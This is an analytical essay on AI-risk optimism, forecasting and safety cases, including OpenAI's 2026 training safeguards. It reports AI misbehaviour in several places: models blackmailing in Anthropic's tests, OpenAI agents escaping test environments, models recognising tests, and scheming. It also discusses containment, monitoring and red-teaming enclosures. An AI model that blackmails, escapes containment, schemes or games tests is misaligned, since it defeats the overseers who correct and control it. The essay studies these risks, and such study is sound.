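People who take a warning seriously may stop it from coming true. Someone who read Anthropic's blackmail results in 2025 might have predicted that the company's next models would fail the same test. The original warning was sound, but that prediction would soon have been wrong, at least partly because Anthropic changed its training in response to the results. The company's researchers could check the effect of this change by comparing models trained with and without the new material.

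Nobody can make that comparison for a catastrophe that would happen only once. Suppose a government thinks a danger is equally likely to be real or imaginary. If it is real, the chance of disaster is 40% without precautions and 5% with them. If it is imaginary, the chance is zero either way. After a period without a disaster, the government should revise its belief that the danger is real as follows.

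| What the government did | Probability that the danger was real, before | After no disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Took no precautions | 50% | 37.5% |
| Took precautions | 50% | 48.7% |

A quiet period after precautions therefore provides almost no evidence about whether they were necessary. A change of 1.3 percentage points is far too small to justify critics in saying that the government wasted its money, or the people who gave the warning in saying that they saved everyone.

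It helps if the person giving the warning states in advance that the risk is 40% if nobody acts and 5% if people take the precautions. If she announces only the 40% and people act on it, her Brier score when nothing happens is 0.16, which is worse than the 0.0025 she would get for the 5%. Announcing both figures also stops her from inventing a successful precaution afterwards to excuse a bad forecast.

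A warning is less useful if it persuades people that nothing will help. In an essay quoted in *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, Dario Amodei called the idea that doom is inevitable "a false and self-fulfilling belief". Such a belief could be false now but become true if enough people gave up. Someone who is sure of disaster has as little reason to take precautions as More's passive optimist, who is sure that everything will be fine.

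People can act on most warnings about AI, and a public duty to be optimistic could discourage useful ones. If Anthropic's researchers had felt obliged to sound optimistic, they might have kept the blackmail results to themselves, and the company would have had less reason to change how it trained the next models.

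## What do safety writers mean by saying that optimism is not a plan?

Safety writers mean that someone who expects AI to turn out well has not yet said what anyone should do to make that happen. They add that confidence can't replace safeguards that someone has checked, because AI builders may get no chance to learn from a serious failure. "Optimism is not a plan" is shorthand for this argument, which safety writers word in many ways. The idea predates the dispute over AI. In 1996 Gordon Sullivan, a former US Army chief of staff, co-wrote a management book called *Hope Is Not a Method*.

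Safety writers often put the argument as a question. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the assurance that developers will keep a "human in the loop", meaning a person who supervises what an AI does. He expects competition to push companies to remove that person once she no longer contributes anything, and he asks, "What's the plan?" Someone could answer him by proposing a law that requires human approval or a way to make approval less burdensome, but not by saying that companies will probably be sensible.

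Max More would have accepted part of this objection, since he criticised passive optimists for expecting a good future without working for it. But a dynamic optimist can work hard on something that won't succeed. Safety writers also want a reason to think the work will succeed, and they want it set out so that someone less hopeful can examine it.

### When the first failure may be the last

Most engineers learn partly from failure. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators find out why, and manufacturers build the next one differently. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this method won't work for superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. They compare superintelligence to a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back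 for repairs after launch. AI developers can test their methods on systems too weak to take over the world, but those methods must work the first time on a system that could. Yudkowsky and Soares also liken AI researchers to alchemists, who could stay hopeful because they didn't understand their materials well enough to see why they would fail.

Experts who do understand their materials can also be wrong. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) recalls Castle Bravo, a 1954 American thermonuclear bomb test. The bomb's designers expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. The designers had a detailed plan and based their confidence on calculations, but they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing, and it added greatly to the explosion.

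Successful tests justify less confidence than people may suppose. Suppose a team runs n independent trials of a containment system and the AI never escapes. The highest escape rate p that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 20 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The team needs 299 trials without a failure to bring that upper bound down to 1%. Even then, the bound applies to the real system only if the trials were representative of it, and a more capable AI might behave differently or recognise that it was being tested.

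The argument depends heavily on whether people could recover from the first serious failure. Someone who expects AI to go wrong in small, visible ways first can reasonably expect developers to learn from those failures, as aircraft makers do. The incidents of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents got out of their test environments, fit that expectation because the company survived them and changed its procedures. They are weaker evidence about an AI that could hide its failures until nobody could correct them.

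### Effort without comforting assumptions

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was a joke, but he meant most of the rest. He thought humanity would almost certainly fail to make AI safe in time, and he urged people to keep working on it anyway. He proposed that they measure their success by how much they raised the log odds of survival. If p is the probability that humanity survives, this is

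log₂(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about one unit, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.06, although both add one percentage point. A person choosing between two projects will pick the same one on either scale, because the one that gives the higher probability also gives the higher log odds. The unit matters mainly for morale. Someone who raises the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% has added only 0.1 percentage points, but she has also added about one unit and can feel that she achieved something. The unit gave Yudkowsky an encouraging way to describe a hopeless estimate, although he distrusted beliefs that people hold because they are encouraging.

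Yudkowsky objected to people encouraging themselves with convenient assumptions. Someone might argue that she may as well assume AI will be easy to control, because her scheme works only if it is, and everyone will die otherwise. Yudkowsky replied that she would be planning for a world she doesn't live in. If her assumption had a 5% chance of being true, to use an invented number, her scheme would have at least a 95% chance of failing.

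| Scheme | Chance of success if the assumption is true | If it is false | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the assumption | 60% | 0% | 3% |
| Does not rely on it | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If she treats the assumption as true, she compares 60% with 4% and chooses the worse scheme. She can safely ignore the other possibilities only if nothing she could do would help in them. People may also make several such assumptions. If a plan depends on five independent assumptions, each with a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 3%.

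Some people who accepted Yudkowsky's forecast disliked his slogan. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* grants, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But it calls the slogan "demotivating and depressing", and so unlikely to help people do that, though it acknowledges that others may react differently. In card games, an "out" is a card that can still rescue a losing hand. A player with four outs among 46 unseen cards has a 9% chance of drawing one next, and she plays as if it is coming because she will lose without it, however she plays. This resembles the convenient assumption Yudkowsky rejected, except that she has counted the cards, knows she will probably lose, and would change her strategy if she saw a better chance.

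Despair is a problem for people with very gloomy forecasts. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* describes someone who cares about humanity's survival but thinks nothing she can do has a decent chance of securing it. She may give up her research and lie in bed depressed, or spend a high tech salary on short-term pleasures. Ideally she would change how she reacts to bad odds, but people rarely manage this. Yudkowsky's answer was to give such people a goal they could make progress on even if humanity still died.

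Tenney and colleagues found that people they had discouraged gave up on puzzles sooner than people they had encouraged, but some people may work better when they expect the worst. "Death with Dignity" probably led some readers to work harder and others to give up, and nobody has measured which group was larger. Writers therefore have good reason to be careful how they present a grim estimate, but not to change the estimate itself.

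### Optimists who attach conditions

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, answered Andreessen's manifesto in November 2023 with the essay "My techno-optimism". He agreed that technology had been enormously good for people and that delaying it usually does harm, but he thought AI was different because it could displace humans as the most capable beings on Earth. He proposed speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as air filtering against epidemics and software that is hard to break into. He called this "d/acc", with the d standing for "defensive", among other things. The idea gives people something definite to do, but they have to be able to tell which technologies are defensive. For example, an AI that finds software flaws can help the owner repair them or help a thief get in.

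Nielsen had more trouble remaining an optimist. He worked on AI until 2015, then began to wonder whether he should work on science and technology at all. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) expects people eventually to discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. He expects superintelligence to hasten that discovery, even if it obeys its users perfectly, because some users will want to do harm.

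Nielsen argues that people can be optimists without ignoring this danger. He compares those who ignore it to a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. A wise optimist would accept the diagnosis and look for a treatment. Nielsen proposes "coceleration", which means speeding up work on safety along with work on capabilities. He thinks the order of inventions matters, since a country that had an effective missile shield before its rivals had missiles would be much safer than one that built it afterwards. In a passage of the essay that the blogger Roland Tanglao (2024) quotes, he advises people to work on protective technologies and on "non-market safety", which companies have no commercial reason to provide and may oppose.

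Nielsen writes that optimists make the future because they have the vision and drive to act, and that good futures tend to come from wise optimists. This is partly true by definition, because we would hardly call someone wise if her optimism led to disaster. He also gives too little credit to worried people, such as the inspector who keeps a reactor from melting down. Nielsen dislikes discussing AI in terms of timelines and probabilities of doom, which he considers an outsider's passive view. But the cancer patient in his example needs to know the odds to choose between surgery and chemotherapy. Nielsen allows for this, since he says prediction should serve imagination and doesn't ask people to stop predicting.

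Jack Clark's October 2025 essay, which angered David Sacks, began with a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only furniture and clothes. Clark thought that when people turn on the light and look at AI, they find real creatures, which their makers don't fully understand. Though optimistic, he thought fear was appropriate because it makes people look closely, and he wanted the public to press AI companies for more information about their systems.

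Dario Amodei has changed his advice more than the others. In October 2024 he published "Machines of Loving Grace", about how good a world with powerful AI could be. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, explains that he had wanted to give people something inspiring to fight for, because he thought accelerationists and safety advocates had both failed to. In that second essay he turned to the dangers and tried to begin a "battle plan" against them. By September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had concluded that companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He proposed three steps, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*:

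1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators continuing access to check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked development.
3. Democratic governments seek cooperation with authoritarian ones where they can, though it will be hard to verify that everyone complies.

He was still as hopeful about the benefits as before, and wrote in the same essay that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His case shows how someone can stay very hopeful about what a technology could do while changing his mind about how fast to build it.

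In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei argued that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how carefully companies train and test their models and on what governments require. He rejected the idea that building AI is like "rolling a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He is right, but people can still estimate how companies and governments are likely to behave. Amodei presumably did so when he put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25% in 2025.

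### Is pessimism a pose?

Optimists sometimes reply that pessimists also choose an attitude and then look for reasons. In his January essay, Amodei warned against "doomerism", by which he meant treating doom as inevitable and, more generally, thinking about AI risks in "a quasi-religious way". He thought sensational voices had become too prominent in 2023 and 2024 and had demanded extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi objected that Amodei was using the word as a slur to lower the status of anyone much more worried than himself. He also thought some of Amodei's descriptions of their views were clearly straw men.

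Pessimism can be a pose. A gloomy forecaster sounds serious, and if the disaster she predicts doesn't happen, people may be too relieved to blame her for being wrong. Tanglao agrees with Nielsen that there is "a hubris in pessimism", and a person does need a lot of confidence in her own foresight to be sure that nobody will find a solution. But a pessimist's motives don't settle whether she is right, and the same is true of an executive who sells AI and calls himself an optimist.

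Actions that require sacrifice are better evidence of sincerity than tone. Duleba (2024) says in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* that MIRI now puts policy and communications ahead of the technical alignment research it was known for. An organisation that only wanted to look profound would have little reason to do that. MIRI's staff therefore probably believe what they say about the danger, though they may be mistaken.

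### What a plan would contain

Engineers in some dangerous industries already use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most advanced AI use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, including training, and to release.

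Suppose the main claim is that an AI won't reach the internet during training. The developer has to divide this into smaller claims, for example that the computers have no outside connection, that the AI can't make one, and that someone would stop it if it tried. She then gives evidence for each. A critic can accept the first claim, reject the second, and say what test would change his mind. He can't do that if the developer offers only her confidence that the AI will stay offline.

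Companies had made such promises before. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, quotes Anthropic's commitment to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

OpenAI went further on 28 September 2026, shortly after pausing training of its most capable models. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called "an aspirational north star". The company admitted that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because AI becomes complex in new ways at each level of capability.

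*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express) and *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (IT之家) describe OpenAI's recommendations. The table compares some of them with the assurances that a merely confident developer might give.

| Assurance | What OpenAI recommends |
|---|---|
| The model will behave well | Check the training data, penalise models that exploit flaws in their tasks, and set limits on how often a model may recognise that it is in a test |
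| It can't get out | Use versions of the model from the training run to attack its own enclosure and find the gaps |
| We would notice | Monitor the model live, store records so that nobody can alter them, and pause the run automatically if nobody answers a serious alert in time |
| The company has thought about it | Have several senior leaders review the safety case, give each of them a veto, and count safety in the performance reviews of those in charge of the run |

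The veto may be the most important item for the dispute over optimism. The most confident company may decide whether a dangerous system is released, but when any one of several reviewers can stop a training run, the most worried reviewer decides whether it continues. If three reviewers each independently had a 20% chance of missing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it only 0.8% of the time. Real reviewers read the same documents and work for the same employer, so the true figure would be higher. These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning at one company, and don't apply when it releases a model.

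Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a huge improvement if OpenAI fully implemented them, but doubted they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries was that a list of dangers covers only the ones people have thought of. Nielsen gives a reason why such a list will always be incomplete: a route to disaster that people can already describe in detail doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. Zvi also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something prevented it or the model gave up.

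A safety case can also rest on optimism, and it is useful only if somebody seriously tries to find out whether it is wrong. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown successfully for decades. As a result, they did the work carelessly and missed serious dangers. Their mistake was almost the same as that of Clifford's shipowner.

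Some people would accept a rough plan now rather than wait too long for a rigorous one. Holden Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, expected that mature methods for managing AI risk could easily take decades to develop. He suggested that companies adopt imperfect commitments early and keep revising them, as they do with their products. He advised critics to focus less on the lack of rigour and more on how often a company revises its commitments and whether it settles the questions it has left open. This advice is sensible if the failures are small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that companies must finish revising before they build a system that could kill everyone.

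### What OpenAI did next

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. It had decided to train frontier models without live internet access, and it used teams of its strongest models to test whether they could break out. OpenAI acknowledged that these requirements slowed its releases.

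Two days earlier, the company had signed agreements with four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will send six people for four months to examine four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not get them to do it.
- They have not tried it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
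- If a model reasoned about doing it, someone could detect that reasoning.

Any of these could turn out to be false, so they are more informative than a statement that OpenAI takes safety seriously. The company can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that METR will assess OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Zvi welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that they would get less access than employees, although Altman had promised outsiders the same access.

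On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common standards for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far superintelligence may surpass people, with limits that could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control. Altman, who had once called techno-optimism the only good solution to the world's problems, wrote that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

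OpenAI proposed to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the probability pᵢ to each word or part of a word that actually comes next, and there are N of them, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that always gave the correct continuation a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower one. Perplexity is a version of the logarithmic score that some forecasters prefer to Brier's. It is convenient but could miss a dangerous improvement. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Outsiders also can't verify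 the figures OpenAI has published.

The proposal also left open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, so Zvi could reasonably ask "What's the plan?" about that too.

### Is a pause a plan?

Accelerationists can reply that stopping is not a plan either. MIRI does have a definite objective, which Duleba states as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because MIRI believes nothing less will prevent human extinction. In 2023 Yudkowsky had already argued that a six-month pause would be far too short. Readers discussing his article in *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* noted that he wanted governments to be willing to attack a data centre that broke an international agreement, and one thought a treaty "with teeth" was plausibly necessary.

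This is a plan in the sense that it names the steps: persuade governments, sign a treaty, inspect data centres and punish violations. The first step is the weakest. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a MIRI representative admitted that its past work would do little to help outsiders judge its future projects, because it intended to try things unlike any it had done before. An optimist could fairly say that MIRI is relying on hope here, although its staff would reply that they don't expect to succeed and are pursuing the best chance they can see.

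If other companies keep going, a company that pauses may lose its influence over what happens next, as Shane Legg warned Yudkowsky in 2008. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. InfoCom reported that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any security incidents. In January 2025, Buterin suggested that makers of AI chips could build in a mechanism that would let governments cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two in an emergency, so that everyone would have to slow down together.

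Whether a pause helps also depends on what people do with the time. As an invented example, suppose AI will become dangerous in four years and making it safe will take six. A six-month pause reduces the gap from two years to eighteen months. Slowing AI development by a third from now on would close it, since four years of progress would then take six. Both results hold only if safety work continues at full speed. If researchers can learn what they need only by studying more capable models, a pause delays the safety work too, and the gap stays at two years.

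## Can beliefs about AI catastrophe be calibrated?

Nobody can directly check whether a person's probability of AI catastrophe is calibrated, because human extinction can happen only once. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance to each of a hundred events, one of which is extinction caused by AI, and she is perfectly calibrated on the other 99. If the true chance of extinction is 50%, the expected number of events rises only from 5 to 5.45, and nobody would notice the difference. But people can check how well she forecasts related events, whether her estimates are consistent with one another, and whether she revises them sensibly.

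### What seven Extropians expected

In 1995 seven Extropians estimated when various technologies would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and machines that would eat asteroids and reproduce. The seven included Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his work on digital money, and Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized molecular nanotechnology. Tabarrok (2023) introduced a retrospective on their answers in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*.

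Drexler did worst. He expected all of these by 2026:

- complete molecular assemblers, the machines that nanotechnology would rely on
- the revival of people preserved by cryonics
- uploaded minds, meaning human minds running on computers
- a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system

None of them has happened, so his errors are still growing. An admirer who defended him as wrong only by a factor of two would be relying on another forecast, that everything on the list will arrive by 2056, after a wait of 61 years instead of 31.

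Drexler's four failed predictions are also less independent than they look. Assemblers were supposed to make the other three much easier to achieve, so one mistake about nanotechnology could explain most of the failures. Yudkowsky made a similar mistake in 1999, when he expected a war with nanotechnology before 2015. He and Drexler disagreed about what the technology would do to people, but both expected it far too soon.

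Someone with a bad record on dates can still be right about other things. In 1986, when hardly anyone else imagined a worldwide hypertext system, Drexler predicted one within about a decade, and the World Wide Web arrived in time. Tabarrok was surprised by how much of today's argument about AI and existential risk had already appeared on the Extropians' mailing list in 1996.

Other amateurs have done better at long range. Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky's blog, reviewed predictions by science-fiction writers, many of them for fifty or more years ahead, and judged the record "fine". Isaac Asimov got about half of his right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Karnofsky thought these writers were much less careful than people who forecast AI today. But without stated probabilities, a hit rate can't show whether anyone was calibrated. A writer who got half his predictions right would have been overconfident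 if he had felt sure of them all, for example.

### The 2022 tournament

In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts) and 89 experts estimated probabilities and debated them over four stages. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Because they could not reward a correct prediction of extinction, they scored long-range answers by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts.

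The table gives their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, as reported in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024).

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate is about eight times the superforecasters'. Months of debate hardly narrowed the gap, although participants could earn money by persuading others. Even the most active participants rarely changed their minds.

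The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The worried participants, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds most. One of the best was whether an evaluation group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Yet they expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Much of the disagreement came from broader views about the world, such as how quickly societies change and how well they adapt.

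### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
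|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four lines, with ratios between 2 and 4. Together, the results probably favour the experts' picture of AI by a ratio closer to that range than to the product of the four ratios, about 65 to 1. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the results are independent, but the rapid improvement of language models explains all four.

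The forecasters also expected green technology to advance much faster than it did, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million, respectively.

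Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, which is the most important result for p(doom). If the accurate forecasters had mostly been worried, or mostly calm, other people would have had some reason to adopt their view. The questions due in 2030 may be more revealing. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts 9%, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists.

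### Newer estimates

The institute's current panel still seems to underestimate the pace of AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defined general AI demandingly, as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Because those dates are conditional, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. In another report that year, the institute concluded from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

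Anyone who learns that AI is progressing faster than she thought should usually raise her estimate of the danger somewhat, since people will have less time to prepare. But she can't tell from the speed of progress what AI will do. The superforecasters of 2022 could have been right about extinction even if they were badly wrong about AI's performance on mathematics tests.

The largest survey of researchers about extinction itself is the one Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts ran in late 2023. They asked what probability people gave to AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5%. When they asked others about the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI, the median was 10%. No one person could consistently give both answers, because losing control is only one way the outcome could happen. Different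 people answered the two questions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the difference suggests that many had no settled estimate. Only about 15% of the researchers they contacted replied, and those who were worried may have been more likely to reply.

### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, think policymakers should ignore all these figures. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must be able to justify doing so to people who disagree, and that nobody has a justification for any particular p(doom). They don't claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, and they consider how a forecaster might justify a p(doom).

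A forecaster could estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe by counting similar past events, as an insurer estimates a driver's risk from accidents among drivers in the same city. The insurer may be off by a fifth or so. For AI, people have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, none of which involved machines more intelligent than people. Comparisons with past cases can also mislead experts. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was sure, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy was relying on his knowledge of conventional explosives, which turned out to be the wrong comparison.

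She could instead calculate the risk from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones happen, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and government will develop. Without one, a worried person could still describe in detail how AI could cause extinction, as Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein gave President Roosevelt specific reasons to think a bomb would work. Nielsen points out that people sensibly hesitate to publish such details, so the public case for the danger may be weaker than the private one.

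Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record, which people usually rely on when deciding whether to trust their judgment, can't show whether they exaggerate very small risks. They imagine many events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. One forecaster always reports the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They estimate that each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before anyone could reliably tell from their Brier scores that the first was better, or a hundred million with the logarithmic score.

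These numbers are so large because the two forecast different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and about 80,000 events would be enough with the Brier score. They would disagree on only about 800 of these, the ones with true probabilities below 1%. Collecting that many low-probability events would be tedious but possible. Testing forecasters on them would show who exaggerates ordinary small risks, though someone who is excellent at forecasting rare floods and bankruptcies might still be very bad at forecasting extinction.

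Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that p(doom) estimates are too high, because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it, and because a high estimate has become a sign of commitment in some circles. They mention reasons why estimates might be too low only in a footnote, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. That may be a sound principle for lawmakers, but someone who wants to know the risk has to consider reasons for error in both directions.

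Another of their reasons is weaker. They think someone who is unsure should report the high end of her range, because the penalty for a mistaken 0% is unlimited under the logarithmic score. But if she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, her best report is the average, about 0.5%. This is fifty times the lower figure, but it doesn't exaggerate the risk. If a coin toss decides whether she draws from an urn with one black ball in a hundred or an urn with one in ten thousand, her chance of drawing black is also about 0.5%.

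The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accused Kapoor and Narayanan of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This largely misses their point, since they accept that a person may assign a probability to anything. Forecasters make the better argument that numbers hold people accountable. Someone who calls a disaster "a real possibility" can claim to have been right whatever happens. If she says 3%, she has to explain why she didn't say 30%, and must change the figure if her reasons change.

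A government can also use a rough estimate without trusting it very far. Suppose a precaution would halve the risk of extinction, and officials think it is worth its cost if it lowers the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. It is then worthwhile if the risk is at least 0.2%, so the median expert and the median superforecaster of 2022 should both support it. Suppose a much more expensive measure, such as stopping AI development, would also halve the risk but had to lower it by a full percentage point to be worthwhile. The risk would then have to be at least 2%, and only the experts' median was that high. Without any estimates, officials couldn't tell which policies the disagreement affects.

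Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks, even if the risk turns out to be negligible. But they also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that this claim is a confident forecast about the same unprecedented event, and that policies should also work if the risk is high. The objection is fair, though Narayanan and Kapoor promised to defend the claim in a later essay.

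Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people attach very different meanings to the same number. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

### Optimism as a conclusion

Unlike More, who recommended optimism as an attitude, the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are optimistic because of what they think the evidence shows. In "AI is easy to control", published in November 2023, they put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

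Belrose and Pope compared controlling an AI with controlling a person. Developers can read and change every number inside a neural network, reward or penalise whatever it does, and test it repeatedly in invented situations, whereas a parent can't see inside a child's brain, adjust it directly, or try out a thousand punishments to see which works. They also thought AIs would pick up human values early in training, before becoming capable enough to deceive anyone, because human writing is full of those values. Each generation of controllable AIs could then help to control the next.

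Steven Byrnes, who researches AI designs modelled on the brain, replied that much of this evidence comes from language models, which learn mainly by imitating people. He expects the most dangerous systems to learn in other ways and depend less on human examples. It is also possible to read every number in a network without understanding it, just as a person can read every letter of a book in a language she doesn't know. Anthropic's success in training its models not to blackmail fits Belrose and Pope's view, but their case for testing is weaker if models can recognise tests.

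In February 2024, Belrose and Pope criticized a common argument for expecting AIs to scheme, that is, to behave well in training only so that they can pursue other goals later. The argument is that far more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than to be sincerely helpful, so training is likely to produce a schemer. They replied that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never learn anything useful. Of the possible networks that fit the training examples, far more fail on new examples than succeed, yet trained networks usually perform well on new examples.

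Evan Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training favours simple solutions, so a proper count should give these more weight, and it would then correctly predict that networks learn. Whether training also favours scheming depends on whether a schemer is simpler than a sincerely helpful AI, which can't be found out by counting goals. Belrose and Pope therefore weakened one argument for a high p(doom), but this isn't evidence that AI is safe, so their 1% estimate has to rest on what they say about control.

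### How far evidence should move people

Bayes' theorem tells each side how much to change its mind. A person starts with the odds she gives to the danger being real and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the danger is real) / P(evidence if it is not)

Suppose something happens that is twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Someone who thought the danger was 5% likely to be real started with odds of 1 to 19, which become 2 to 19, or 9.5%. Someone who thought it was 50% likely started with even odds, which become 2 to 1, or 67%.

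| Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.12% | 0.24% |
| 1% | 2% |
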